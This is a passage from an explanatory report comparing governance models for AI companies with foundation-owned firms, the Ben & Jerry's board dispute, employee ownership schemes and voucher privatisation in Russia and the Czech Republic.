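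The mission is also hard to enforce because it is broad. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Boston 25 News that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models and said Anthropic wouldn't bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to improve its own AI. The shareholders couldn't hold Amodei to his promise, but the trust's four directors could if the trustees had filled those seats with people prepared to vote against him.

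## What is the record of companies owned by foundations and trusts?

Companies owned by foundations have mostly earned about as much as other companies and lasted longer, though nobody has shown that foundation ownership is the reason. Most of these foundations want their company to make money, because they spend its dividends on schools or research. The guardians of the AI firms are supposed to give up profit when the mission requires it, which is harder. The closest precedent is the independent board of Ben & Jerry's. The ice cream maker's parent company eventually pushed the directors out.

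### How an industrial foundation works

A founder usually creates an industrial foundation by giving it the controlling shares in a company. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) explains that this gift is irreversible and that the foundation has no owners or members. The foundation's board members usually appoint their own successors.

A hostile buyer can't buy a foundation, because a foundation has no shares. The buyer could bid for the company the foundation owns, but the foundation's board would have to agree to sell, and the founding document may forbid that. For example, the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Germany owns the optics company Carl Zeiss, and its statutes don't let it sell the shares.

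Economists long expected companies owned by foundations to perform badly, because nobody gains personally from watching the managers and a lazy or extravagant foundation board can stay in place for decades.

In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg distinguish businesses that a nonprofit controls for their income from those it controls to make them follow its mission. Novo Nordisk and Hershey are mainly in the income group, while OpenAI is in the mission group.

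| Company | Who controls it | Controller's equity | Controller's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch | Industrial trust | Almost none | 93% |
| Novo Nordisk | Novo Nordisk Foundation | About 28% | About 77% |
| Hershey | School trust | Under a third | About 80% |

### Bosch: one body gets the dividends, another gets the votes

The German engineering group Bosch separates cash-flow rights from control rights almost completely. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of its equity but has no control rights, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard University quoted earlier on Anthropic's trust. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the other 7%.

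If Bosch pays €100 million in dividends, the charity receives about €94 million, but it has no say over who runs the company. The trust's members can take a long view because they don't depend on the dividends, and the charity can't make the company pay out too much to fund its projects. But the trust's members include former senior Bosch executives, so the people who supervise management have often been part of it.

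Anthropic's trust, like Bosch's, has votes but no financial stake. Unlike Anthropic, Bosch has no outside investors who could complain that the trust was wasting their money.

### Novo Nordisk: a foundation replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic and Wegovy, through shares with ten votes each. Its share of the votes exceeds its share of the equity by about 49 percentage points, close to Mark Zuckerberg's gap at Meta.

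In 2025 the foundation used those votes. The American company Eli Lilly was taking Novo Nordisk's customers, and the share price had fallen by more than half since mid-2024. The chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, lost his job in May. In October the board wanted to add some new directors and keep most of the old ones, but the foundation wanted to replace more of them.

The chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. In November shareholders elected a new chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who was a former chief executive of the company and also chaired the foundation.

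So a foundation with 28% of the equity can replace most of a company's board within weeks. Nobody reversed its decision, whereas staff and Microsoft reversed the OpenAI board's decision in 2023. But the foundation and the other shareholders both wanted better commercial results, so the episode is weak evidence that a foundation could make a company give up sales for safety. Novo Nordisk also has a version of OpenAI's problem, because Sørensen chairs both the foundation and the company and would have to judge his own performance.

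### Hershey: who supervises the trustees?

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a boarding school for children from poor families. The trust appoints every director of the company.

In July 2002 the Hershey trust's trustees decided to sell the Hershey company because more than half of the trust's money was invested in it. The share price rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on the news, and the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion. People in the town of Hershey feared that a buyer would close factories. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, asked a court to stop the sale and won a temporary order. In September the trustees called off the sale, and the shares dropped to about $65.

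Klick and Sitkoff estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008) that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million lost by the trust. They argued that the attorney general had harmed the children he was supposed to protect. Their calculation leaves out what the town would have lost if factories had closed, so it doesn't settle whether the public was better off. But it shows that an official who supervises a charity may put voters ahead of the charity's beneficiaries.

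The trustees have given the state other reasons to intervene. In 2006 the trust paid about $12 million for a golf course whose sellers included the chocolate company's chief executive. Critics said the course was worth far less. The attorney general's investigation ended in 2013 with new rules and no finding of wrongdoing. After another inquiry into trustees' pay, spending and conflicts of interest, the trust agreed in 2016 that several long-serving trustees would leave and that future ones would serve at most ten years.

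### Do foundation-owned companies do better?

Much of the evidence comes from Denmark, where Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare them with companies with other kinds of owners. According to its abstract, foundation-owned companies had much more stable ownership, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour.

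Replacing managers less often could mean that a firm's owners are patient, or that nobody is checking on the managers. Earlier studies of German and Danish companies offer limited evidence against the second explanation. They found that foundation-owned firms did no worse on average than others, and perhaps slightly better, on measures such as profitability, growth and share returns. If their managers were badly out of control, the firms ought to have done worse.

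Thomsen says in Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* that industrial foundations live five times longer than other types of companies. But founders choose which companies to give away, and few would set up a foundation to own a business that was about to fail.

A made-up example shows how much this selection could matter. Suppose there are 100 companies, of which 20 are sturdy and last 50 years, while the other 80 last 10 years. Founders give 10 of the sturdy ones to foundations. Foundation-owned companies then last 50 years on average. The other 90 last

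(10 × 50 + 80 × 10) / 90 ≈ 14.4 years.

The foundation-owned companies survive about three and a half times as long, even though the foundations did nothing for them. To measure the effect of foundation ownership, researchers would need to compare similar companies that did and didn't end up with a foundation for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and such companies are hard to find. Long survival isn't always good. Hershey's shareholders, for example, would have been richer if the company had lost its independence in 2002.

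Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped fund the project behind the 2018 study by Thomsen and colleagues, as disclosed in a correction to the paper. The grant agreement guaranteed the researchers' scientific freedom, and the funding doesn't make their results wrong, but more research by people without such grants would be useful.

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) studied more than 100 Danish companies and found that they did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's managers and board. This is only a correlation, but it counts against OpenAI's claim that having nine people on both the foundation's board and the company's board is a strength. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from several countries, considers foundation ownership financially sustainable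 but warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted".

### Ben & Jerry's: the guardians lose

Unilever, a consumer-goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to an independent board. According to Fried and Reiter, nine of the eleven directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. These nine were responsible for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations, so the staff who carried out decisions answered to Unilever's appointee.

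The board and Unilever avoided open conflict for about twenty years. The board says that in 2008 it objected to closing a factory in Vermont and that Unilever kept the factory open.

In May 2021 Ben & Jerry's board apparently decided that selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's values, and in July the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Israeli law didn't let the licensee exclude the West Bank while selling in Israel. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added to the announcement that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. Several American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities.

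In June 2022 Unilever transferred the local business to the licensee, which allowed him to sell the ice cream in both places indefinitely, even though the directors had wanted to end those sales.

Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit on directors that counted years already served, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026 six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

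In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims in the old directors' lawsuit and part of an eighth, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). He held that the merger agreement didn't let them sue on the company's behalf over the appointment and removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules.

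Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the appointments were improper and undermined the mission's independence. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

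### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter warn about companies that take investors' money but let guardians who choose their own successors put a conflicting mission ahead of profit. They count only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors could not dismiss the guardians at the first two, and both companies had a public crisis.

Fried and Reiter point out that a mission such as benefiting humanity has no agreed measure. A company can't pay guardians according to how well they pursue it, and investors can't replace guardians who pursue it badly. The guardians may therefore take a stand without working out whether they can win. Investors, staff or a parent company then retaliate, and the mission may end up worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because it hurts both the investors and the mission.

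They expect that because shareholders can remove Anthropic's trust, at least under the rules before the listing, its trustees will act moderately and shareholders will rarely need to use this power. Fried told Gioino that the guardians can push things in a certain direction but "they can't go too far" (*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, 2026).

The warning is useful, but two failures aren't enough to estimate how often guardians fail. Successes are also hard to count, because outsiders usually hear nothing when a guardian persuades a chief executive to drop a bad plan, as may have happened with the Vermont factory.

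The cost to Unilever is uncertain too. Fried and Reiter say its shares lost almost $10 billion over a very short period around the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results then. Gioino puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, when Unilever also tried and failed to buy GSK's consumer-health business. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes he and Reiter discuss.

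Ben & Jerry's directors also had much weaker powers than the AI firms' guardians. They couldn't appoint the chief executive or stop Unilever from transferring the Israeli business. The OpenAI Foundation appoints its company's whole board, and Anthropic's trust can elect most of Anthropic's board. Those guardians' decisions should be more likely to last, provided they can keep the staff and the computing power.

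### Which of the helpful conditions do AI firms share?

The older foundations had several advantages that probably helped them keep control, and the AI firms share only some of them.

| Condition | Bosch, Novo Nordisk and Hershey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth behind the controlling body | Large stakes, at Bosch in a separate charity | A large stake, mostly on paper | None, apart from modest funding for the trust's expenses |
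| Legal supervision | Danish law covers Novo Nordisk's foundation; Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises Hershey's trust | Two state attorneys general | Some large, long-term shareholders could enforce the trust's terms before the listing |
| Technology | Usually changes over years | Changes within months | Changes within months |
| Need for outside capital | Small | Very large | Very large |

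The need for capital is probably the biggest difference. In 2025 Bosch completed the largest purchase in its history, a heating and cooling business that cost about $8 billion, without selling shares to the public. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. Unlike a company that funds itself, a company that needs new money every year cannot ignore investors who dislike its foundation.

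A foundation also can't easily keep its share of a company that grows by selling new shares. To keep its 26% of OpenAI through the $122 billion round, the OpenAI Foundation would have had to buy about $32 billion of new shares, but nearly all its wealth was already in OpenAI.

Of these conditions, OpenAI most fully shares legal supervision. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over its restructuring, as Pennsylvania's intervened at Hershey. Anthropic's trust isn't a charity, so no attorney general has the same role there. The shareholders who could enforce the trust's terms may be the same people whose profits a cautious trustee would reduce.

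The older foundations had time to correct mistakes because their companies' technology changed slowly. A chocolate maker sells much the same products every year, so a trustee who misjudges the business can usually try again. Novo Nordisk's foundation replaced the board more than a year after the shares began to fall, and the company still had its factories and patents. An AI firm could train and release several models in that time, and the people overseeing it couldn't recall a model once someone had copied its weights.

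## What power do employees gain from owning shares?

Employees of AI firms own stakes worth many billions of dollars, but few carry a vote that could change who sits on the board. Staff have power mainly because they are hard to replace. Owning shares can make them bolder, but it also gives them a reason to want the company to grow fast. In other industries, workers have owned most of a company, elected its managers or filled a third of its board, with mixed results.

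### What do the staff receive?

OpenAI's stock pay averages about $1.5 million per employee and equals about 46% of its revenue, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune attributes the amount to competition for staff.

A *stock option* is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed today. A *restricted stock unit*, or RSU, is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually staying for a set time. OpenAI also used *profit participation units*, which are essentially rights to future profits, according to Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. Sherwood News compares them to profit interests, which usually pay out only on growth in the company's value after the grant. Holders didn't have to pay anything to realise the units' value, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a guide by the wealth manager Aspiriant.

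Suppose an engineer joins Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, when its shares are worth $10. She might receive 10,000 units of any of the three.

| Grant | Worth if the share price falls to $8 | Worth if it rises to $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Options to buy at $10 | Nothing | $400,000 |
| RSUs | $80,000 | $500,000 |
| Profit units that count growth above $10 | Nothing | $400,000 |

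She earns the grant gradually, often over four years, which is called *vesting*. If she leaves early, she loses the part that hasn't vested.

None of the three grants carries a vote, because only shares do. When options and RSUs become shares, the votes usually give employees little power. Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, which have no votes. Meta's staff get one vote a share, but Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes without theirs. OpenAI's shareholders can't elect directors, and Anthropic's staff can't outvote the founders' 50.1% (their Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters).

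### Who decides when staff can sell?

A private company's shares have no public market, so staff usually need the company's permission to sell. Many companies organise a *tender offer*, in which a buyer offers to buy shares from many holders at a fixed price until a deadline. If the buyer is an outside investor, the company receives no money and nobody's stake is diluted. If the company buys back its own shares, the remaining holders' percentages rise.

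OpenAI's December 2024 tender was open to about 400 current and former employees. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reports that SoftBank offered $210 a share for up to $1.6 billion of stock that holders had received more than two years earlier. Current employees could sell $10 million each, but OpenAI guaranteed former employees only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell. OpenAI's earlier tender rules had also penalised people who left for competitors.

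In Anthropic's 2025 buyback, people with at least two years' service could sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

Negi's *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* reports that more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion of OpenAI stock in October 2025, and that about 75 of them each sold the $30 million maximum. Those 75 would have received about $2.25 billion, or about a third of the money.

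A *lock-up* stops insiders from selling shares for a time after a listing. Anthropic's ends in stages. Up to about 1.6 billion shares held by staff and some other shareholders could become eligible for sale in the first 76 days, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* says that employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. Most must then use trading plans that fix the number, price and date in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling.

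These plans reduce insider trading and let managers speak more openly to staff. They also stop an employee who loses faith in the company from selling straight away. Every sale to an outsider reduces the staff's collective stake, so a company has to keep making new grants if it wants to stay partly employee-owned.

### A stake pulls in two directions

Staff who have sold some shares can afford to resign. The company then has to offer their replacements large share grants too, which makes experienced staff expensive to lose. If many threaten to leave together, they can force a board to back down, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

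Suppose a tester at Larch has $3 million of vested shares and $1 million of unvested shares, and thinks a new model needs four more months of work. If the delay would cut Larch's value by 5%, it would cost her $200,000. If she resigned in protest, she would lose the unvested $1 million, and the people whom an unsafe model might harm wouldn't compensate her for either loss.

An employee who owns shares may still speak up. Many people join AI firms because they care about safety, and they also have reason to fear a disaster that would destroy the share price. But shares mostly reward growth, and they give all the employees who hold them the same incentive. OpenAI's staff had a lucrative share sale pending when they defeated the board, so their victory is poor evidence that employees would use their power to slow a company down.

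### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke it. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that month that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for life and treated even acknowledging the agreement as a violation (quoted in Willison, 2024). Vox later reported that some people had been given only seven days to sign, and that OpenAI could also keep former employees out of share sales.

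A California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and said he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents from April 2023, with his signature, that set up the holding company for employees' equity and gave it broad powers to take units back. Altman may not have read the documents, but he was responsible for what he signed. Gizmodo writes that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the provisions as well.

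On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides. Kwon apologised.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. He has said that the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth. In June he and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him describing OpenAI as "recklessly racing" to be first to build AGI.

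OpenAI never cancelled any units, but this is only a partial defence. Someone with $2 million of vested units who sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking out faces an expected loss of $100,000. Nobody can count the people who stayed silent for that reason. The units gave staff a claim on profits, but because OpenAI could cancel them, it also had some control over staff, even after they had left.

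OpenAI dropped the policy within a week of the first report. Publicity worked quickly here, though only after someone had accepted the loss.

### How has worker ownership worked elsewhere?

The best-known schemes divide cash-flow and control rights in very different ways.

| Scheme | Workers' claim on profits | Workers' power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| United Airlines, from 1994 | 55% of the stock | 3 of 12 directors, and some vetoes |
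| Mondragon, from 1956 | Profits credited to members' accounts | One vote each to elect the board |
| Swedish wage-earner funds, from 1984 | None directly; returns went to the pension system | Up to 8% of a company's votes for each fund |
| German one-third rule | None | One-third of the supervisory board |

### United Airlines: a majority of the stock and a quarter of the board

In 1994, pilots, machinists and non-union salaried staff at United Airlines gave up about $4.9 billion in pay and benefits over several years in return for 55% of the company's stock. They received it through an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds an employer's shares on its workers' behalf. The flight attendants' union stayed out, so thousands of employees had no part in the deal.

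The scheme did well at first, and the share price roughly quadrupled by late 1997. The unions also had influence. In 1998 they opposed making the president, John Edwardson, the next chief executive, and he left.

But the pay cuts were due to end in 2000, and the pilots wanted their money back. That summer many refused to work overtime, United cancelled thousands of flights, and the pilots won raises of more than 20%. A pilot with a small fraction of the stock receives all of his own raise but bears very little of its cost. United went bankrupt in December 2002, and the workers' shares lost nearly all their value. Most workers hadn't been able to sell them while employed there.

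Employee ownership probably didn't cause United's bankruptcy. Hijackers had crashed two of its planes on 11 September 2001, air travel had slumped, and US Airways, which had no employee ownership plan, went bankrupt four months before United. United's experience shows more clearly that owning shares doesn't make employees think like shareholders. It also shows how dangerous it is to have your job and savings in the same company, as many employees of AI firms do.

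### Mondragon: one member, one vote

Mondragon is a group of about 80 cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. It began with a small factory in 1956 and now employs about 70,000 people. A new worker-member contributes roughly €15,000. Each cooperative credits part of its profits to its members' accounts. Members can withdraw the balance when they leave or retire, but they can't sell their membership to an outsider.

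Each member has one vote, regardless of how much is in their account. The members elect a governing council, which appoints the chief executive. Pay is fairly equal, with top managers typically earning about six times as much as the lowest-paid members. Members have often voted to cut their own pay in bad years, and a cooperative in trouble can move people to other cooperatives in the group.

Mondragon's best-known business, the appliance maker Fagor, failed in 2013 after the other cooperatives declined to lend it more money, though they found jobs or early retirement for most of its members. Fagor had sold nonvoting securities to small savers, who lost heavily. Many people at Mondragon's foreign factories aren't members, so they have no vote.

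Mondragon has lasted 70 years and spreads control much more widely than any frontier AI firm. But its model doesn't solve the problem of raising capital. If Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had to pay the $69.8 billion it owes within twelve months, each would owe about $13 million.

That means workers can't be the main source of money, but a charter could still let them elect directors however small their stake, as Anthropic's charter does for its trust.

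### Sweden: a plan to make unions the majority owners

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main blue-collar union confederation, proposed in 1975 that workers become owners without paying for their shares. Swedish unions negotiated similar pay for similar jobs across companies. The most profitable companies could have paid more, so their shareholders gained from the unions' restraint. Under Meidner's plan, larger companies would issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-controlled funds, which would keep them permanently.

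This is the dilution formula from the second section put to a different use. If annual profit is a fraction *r* of the company's value, the old owners' share after *n* years is

(1 − 0.2*r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At an annual profit of 10%, the existing owners' share falls below half after 35 years. At 20% this takes about 17 years, and at 5% about 69. The most profitable businesses would therefore pass to the unions first.

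The confederation adopted the plan in 1976, and business owners fought it for years. The Social Democratic government passed a much weaker law in 1983. Instead of making companies issue shares, as the plan had proposed, the law had five regional funds buy shares on the stock market with money from a profits tax and a payroll charge. Each fund could hold at most 8% of a listed company's votes, so the five together could not reach half. Tens of thousands of people marched against the law in Stockholm that October.

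The funds received new money only until 1990. A centre-right government took office in 1991 and abolished them, and much of the money went to research foundations. Because the funds never gave unions control, the Swedish experience doesn't show how union control would work. It mainly shows that owners will resist a plan to dilute away their stakes long before it takes effect, and that a later parliament can end such a scheme.

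Meidner's formula would also work slowly at today's AI firms, because it depends on profits. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. A fifth of the second-quarter profit is about $195 million, or less than 0.02% of the company at its listing price, and the third quarter would have added nothing.

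### What happens when workers elect directors?

*Codetermination* gives workers a legal right to elect some of a company's directors without owning shares. In Germany, these directors sit on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Workers generally elect a third of the board in companies with more than 500 employees and half in companies with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties.

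*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) uses a change in the law to study the effects of worker directors. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to give workers a third of the board seats, even after the reform, while those founded later were exempt unless they grew past 500 employees. Companies founded shortly before and after that date should otherwise be similar. Simply comparing companies with and without worker directors would reveal little, because they also differ in size and age.

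They might still differ if, say, 1995 was a bad year to start a business. As a check, Jäger and colleagues therefore looked at limited liability companies, whose rules didn't change. The effect of worker directors is then

(older corporations − newer corporations) − (older LLCs − newer LLCs).

They found no effect of worker directors on wages, pay differences between workers or labour's share of income. But in the long run, older companies with worker directors had 40% to 50% more capital, such as buildings and machines, than comparable newer companies without them.

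Many economists would have predicted the opposite. Grossman and Hart argue that owners invest less if they expect someone else to take part of the gain, and workers with board seats might use them to demand higher pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* suggests that the seats instead let workers bargain over investment or helped the two sides talk regularly.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining add, in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the wage effect was no larger in industries with more works councils or higher profits, so they think the result may extend beyond Germany. That's reasonable for wages, though AI engineers with million-dollar stock grants are very different from the workers in the sample.

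The study is good evidence that a minority of worker directors doesn't deter investment. It isn't direct evidence on whether those directors restrain managers, because shareholders hold two-thirds of the seats and can outvote them when the shareholders agree with each other. At an AI firm, more investment would probably mean more chips and larger models, not necessarily more caution.

### Can workers agree on anything?

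Hansmann's main objection to worker ownership is that workers want different things from the company. Suppose a reorganisation at Larch would give 51 employees $10,000 each and cost the other 49 $20,000 each. It would pass by 51 votes to 49, although the gains come to $510,000 and the losses to $980,000. Investors with equal shares rarely have this problem, because a higher share price benefits them all equally.

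United's history fits this fairly well, since the pilots, machinists and flight attendants each looked after their own pay. Mondragon partly avoids the problem by keeping pay differences small, which an AI firm could hardly do. Some of OpenAI's staff sold $30 million of stock in one tender, while recent hires couldn't sell any.

German codetermination partly answers Hansmann's objection, because workers with different jobs manage to elect representatives who don't seem to paralyse the board. But those representatives are usually a minority, so the company can reach decisions even if they quarrel. The objection is much weaker when workers elect a third of the board than when they elect all of it.

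Another reply is that an AI firm's investors don't all want the same thing either. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic but also compete with it, though Anthropic limits the problem by giving such partners non-voting shares.

Giving employees large stakes would also reduce the differences among them, since everyone would want the share price to rise. But staff who vote like investors add little to a board that investors already influence. If the aim is to have a director who will ask for four more months of testing, worker directors are probably more useful when they don't have a fortune at stake, but AI firms are unlikely to employ many people in that position.

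### Proposals for AI firms

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein, proposes that AI firms give workers a formal say through committees and perhaps board seats. These would include support staff as well as elite engineers. It also suggests councils of experts and members of the public, one of which could hold a board seat.

Its example of employee ownership is the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, which listed in 2021 and gave employees shares with ten votes each. As with founder shares, employees would have a majority of the votes once they held more than one-eleventh of the equity in this form. But a founder who works at the company is also an employee, so the scheme can protect founders as well as staff. Ginkgo's share price fell by more than 95% in the three years after it listed, and the company dismissed many workers. Its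 products disappointed and biotech shares fell generally, so this is weak evidence against the voting scheme, though Ginkgo isn't a success story for it.

Employee voting stock needs no new law and doesn't require staff to raise capital. A company would have to adopt it while the founders still wanted something from the staff, because Zuckerberg or Musk could now vote it down. A law could give employees a vote at companies that refuse. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, introduced in 2018 but never passed, would have let employees elect at least 40% of the directors of very large American companies.

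The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees may lack the information they need and may not act in the public interest when a small elite has a lot of money at stake. This seems right, and it's a reason to give employees a minority of board seats rather than full control. Two staff directors out of seven couldn't force a release, but they would see the board's papers and, if confidentiality rules allowed, could tell the trustees or the safety committee about a warning that managers had ignored.

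### What is left if AI does more of the work?

Threatening to leave gives staff leverage only because the company needs them. If AI learns to improve AI, the company may need its current researchers much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan.

Suppose a walkout by Larch's 100 researchers would cost it $10 million a week. If AI systems could do 80% of their work, the loss might fall to $2 million a week, and Larch could wait much longer before giving in. But the loss might not fall that far if the systems can't finish anything without the ten people who check their results, because those ten could stop the whole laboratory. Still, ten people are easier to pay off or replace than a hundred, and their interests are further from everyone else's.

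Legal rights would last longer than this bargaining power. If Larch's charter lets staff elect two directors, they keep that right even when management no longer fears a strike. Staff who want such rights should ask for them now, while companies still pay them millions of dollars to stay.

The seats would also need protection, because a company chooses its own employees. If Larch shrinks from 1,000 people to 50, the managers who choose which 50 stay also choose who can vote. A charter could reduce this risk by letting former employees keep their votes for several years, though many of them would still own Larch's shares.

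## Do shares that cannot be sold keep ownership spread out?

A ban on selling shares can keep them with the people who first received them, but it doesn't give those people control of the company. Alaska Native corporations began with nearly equal holdings in the 1970s, and most of their shares still belong to the original holders and their heirs. In China the state held most of the non-tradable shares, so the ban kept ownership concentrated. The Russian and Czech governments gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares or hand to a fund, and insiders and fund managers soon had most of the power.

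### Why do widely held shares gather in few hands?

A person with one share in a large company often needs cash more than a rich buyer does. She may also have no idea what the share is worth, while the company's managers know a lot about its value. Her one vote won't decide whether a buyer takes control, so she gains nothing by refusing a bad offer on her own.

Suppose shares in Larch, the imaginary AI company from the first section, are worth $100 each while ownership is spread out. A buyer offers $80 a share, but he would run Larch for his own benefit, which would reduce the value of each share to $70.

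| What the other holders do | She sells | She keeps her share |
|---|---|---|
| Most of them sell | $80 | $70 |
| Most of them refuse | $80 | $100 |

All the holders would be better off if they all refused. But anyone who expects the others to sell should sell too, so they may all accept $80 for shares worth $100.

Small shareholders can also turn away a good buyer. If a better manager would raise the value of each share to $130 but offers $120, each holder does best to keep her share and wait for the gain, so the bid fails.

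People who understand a company are less likely to sell too early. Anthropic's staff sold less than the $6 billion of stock that buyers wanted in a tender offer that valued the company at $350 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Sources*. The employees held on to their shares ahead of the listing, and Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed. Most citizens would know much less about an AI company than its engineers do, so they would be more likely to sell too early.

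### How few sellers does a buyer need?

Suppose a country gives each of its 10 million adults one share in Larch, with one vote, and these are the only shares. A buyer who wants a certain majority needs 5,000,001 of them, but many small holders don't vote. If a fraction *t* of the remaining shares votes, and all of them vote against the buyer, he wins once his fraction *b* satisfies

*b* > *t*(1 − *b*), which means *b* > *t* / (1 + *t*).

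| Turnout among the other holders | Stake the buyer needs | Approximate number of sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 million |
| 50% | 33.3% | 3.3 million |
| 20% | 16.7% | 1.7 million |
| 5% | 4.8% | 480,000 |

An existing large shareholder needs to buy from even fewer citizens. If citizens own 20% of Larch, investors 35% and the founder 45%, the founder gets a full majority by buying from just over a quarter of the citizens. If only a fifth of the citizens vote, she outvotes everyone else by 45 to 39 without buying anything.

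A ban on sales would stop anyone from buying up the shares, but it wouldn't make holders vote. If only 5% of 10 million holders voted, about 250,000 people, a majority of the 500,000 voters, could decide an election. Somebody who collected *proxies* (permissions to vote on absent holders' behalf) could become as powerful as a buyer without paying for any shares.

### Russia: insiders paid less

From 1992 the Russian government offered every citizen a voucher, which they could sell for cash, exchange for shares in a state company or hand to an investment fund. By 1 July 1994, two-thirds of Russian industry was in private hands and 40 million Russians owned shares, according to *Privatizing Russia* by Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, who had all taken part in the reform.

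Control was much less widely spread. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies in closed auctions, at much lower prices than outsiders paid in open ones. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, about 500 funds collected 23.2% of the vouchers but ended up with only 5.7% of the ownership of privatised companies. In *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms*, Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski surveyed 148 funds with shares in about 5,000 companies. They argue that the funds, like most outside investors, had little influence because insiders dominated the firms.

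The rules for the first sale therefore caused much of the concentration, and a ban on reselling shares wouldn't have prevented it. Defenders reply that no better scheme was politically possible in Russia, because managers and workers could have blocked a plan that gave them less.

The *loans-for-shares* auctions of late 1995 were a separate scheme and created some of the best-known Russian fortunes. The government borrowed from a few banks and offered shares in oil and metals companies as security. It didn't repay, and the banks then sold the shares, often to businesses they were connected to. These auctions didn't use vouchers, so they provide little evidence of what citizens do with their own shares.

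### The Czech Republic: funds collected the vouchers

Czech citizens could buy 1,000 voucher points for about $30 and bid them for shares in state companies. Few people had the expertise to value those companies, as *Investment Privatization* points out, and at first few signed up. Fewer than a million had registered by the end of 1991, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*.

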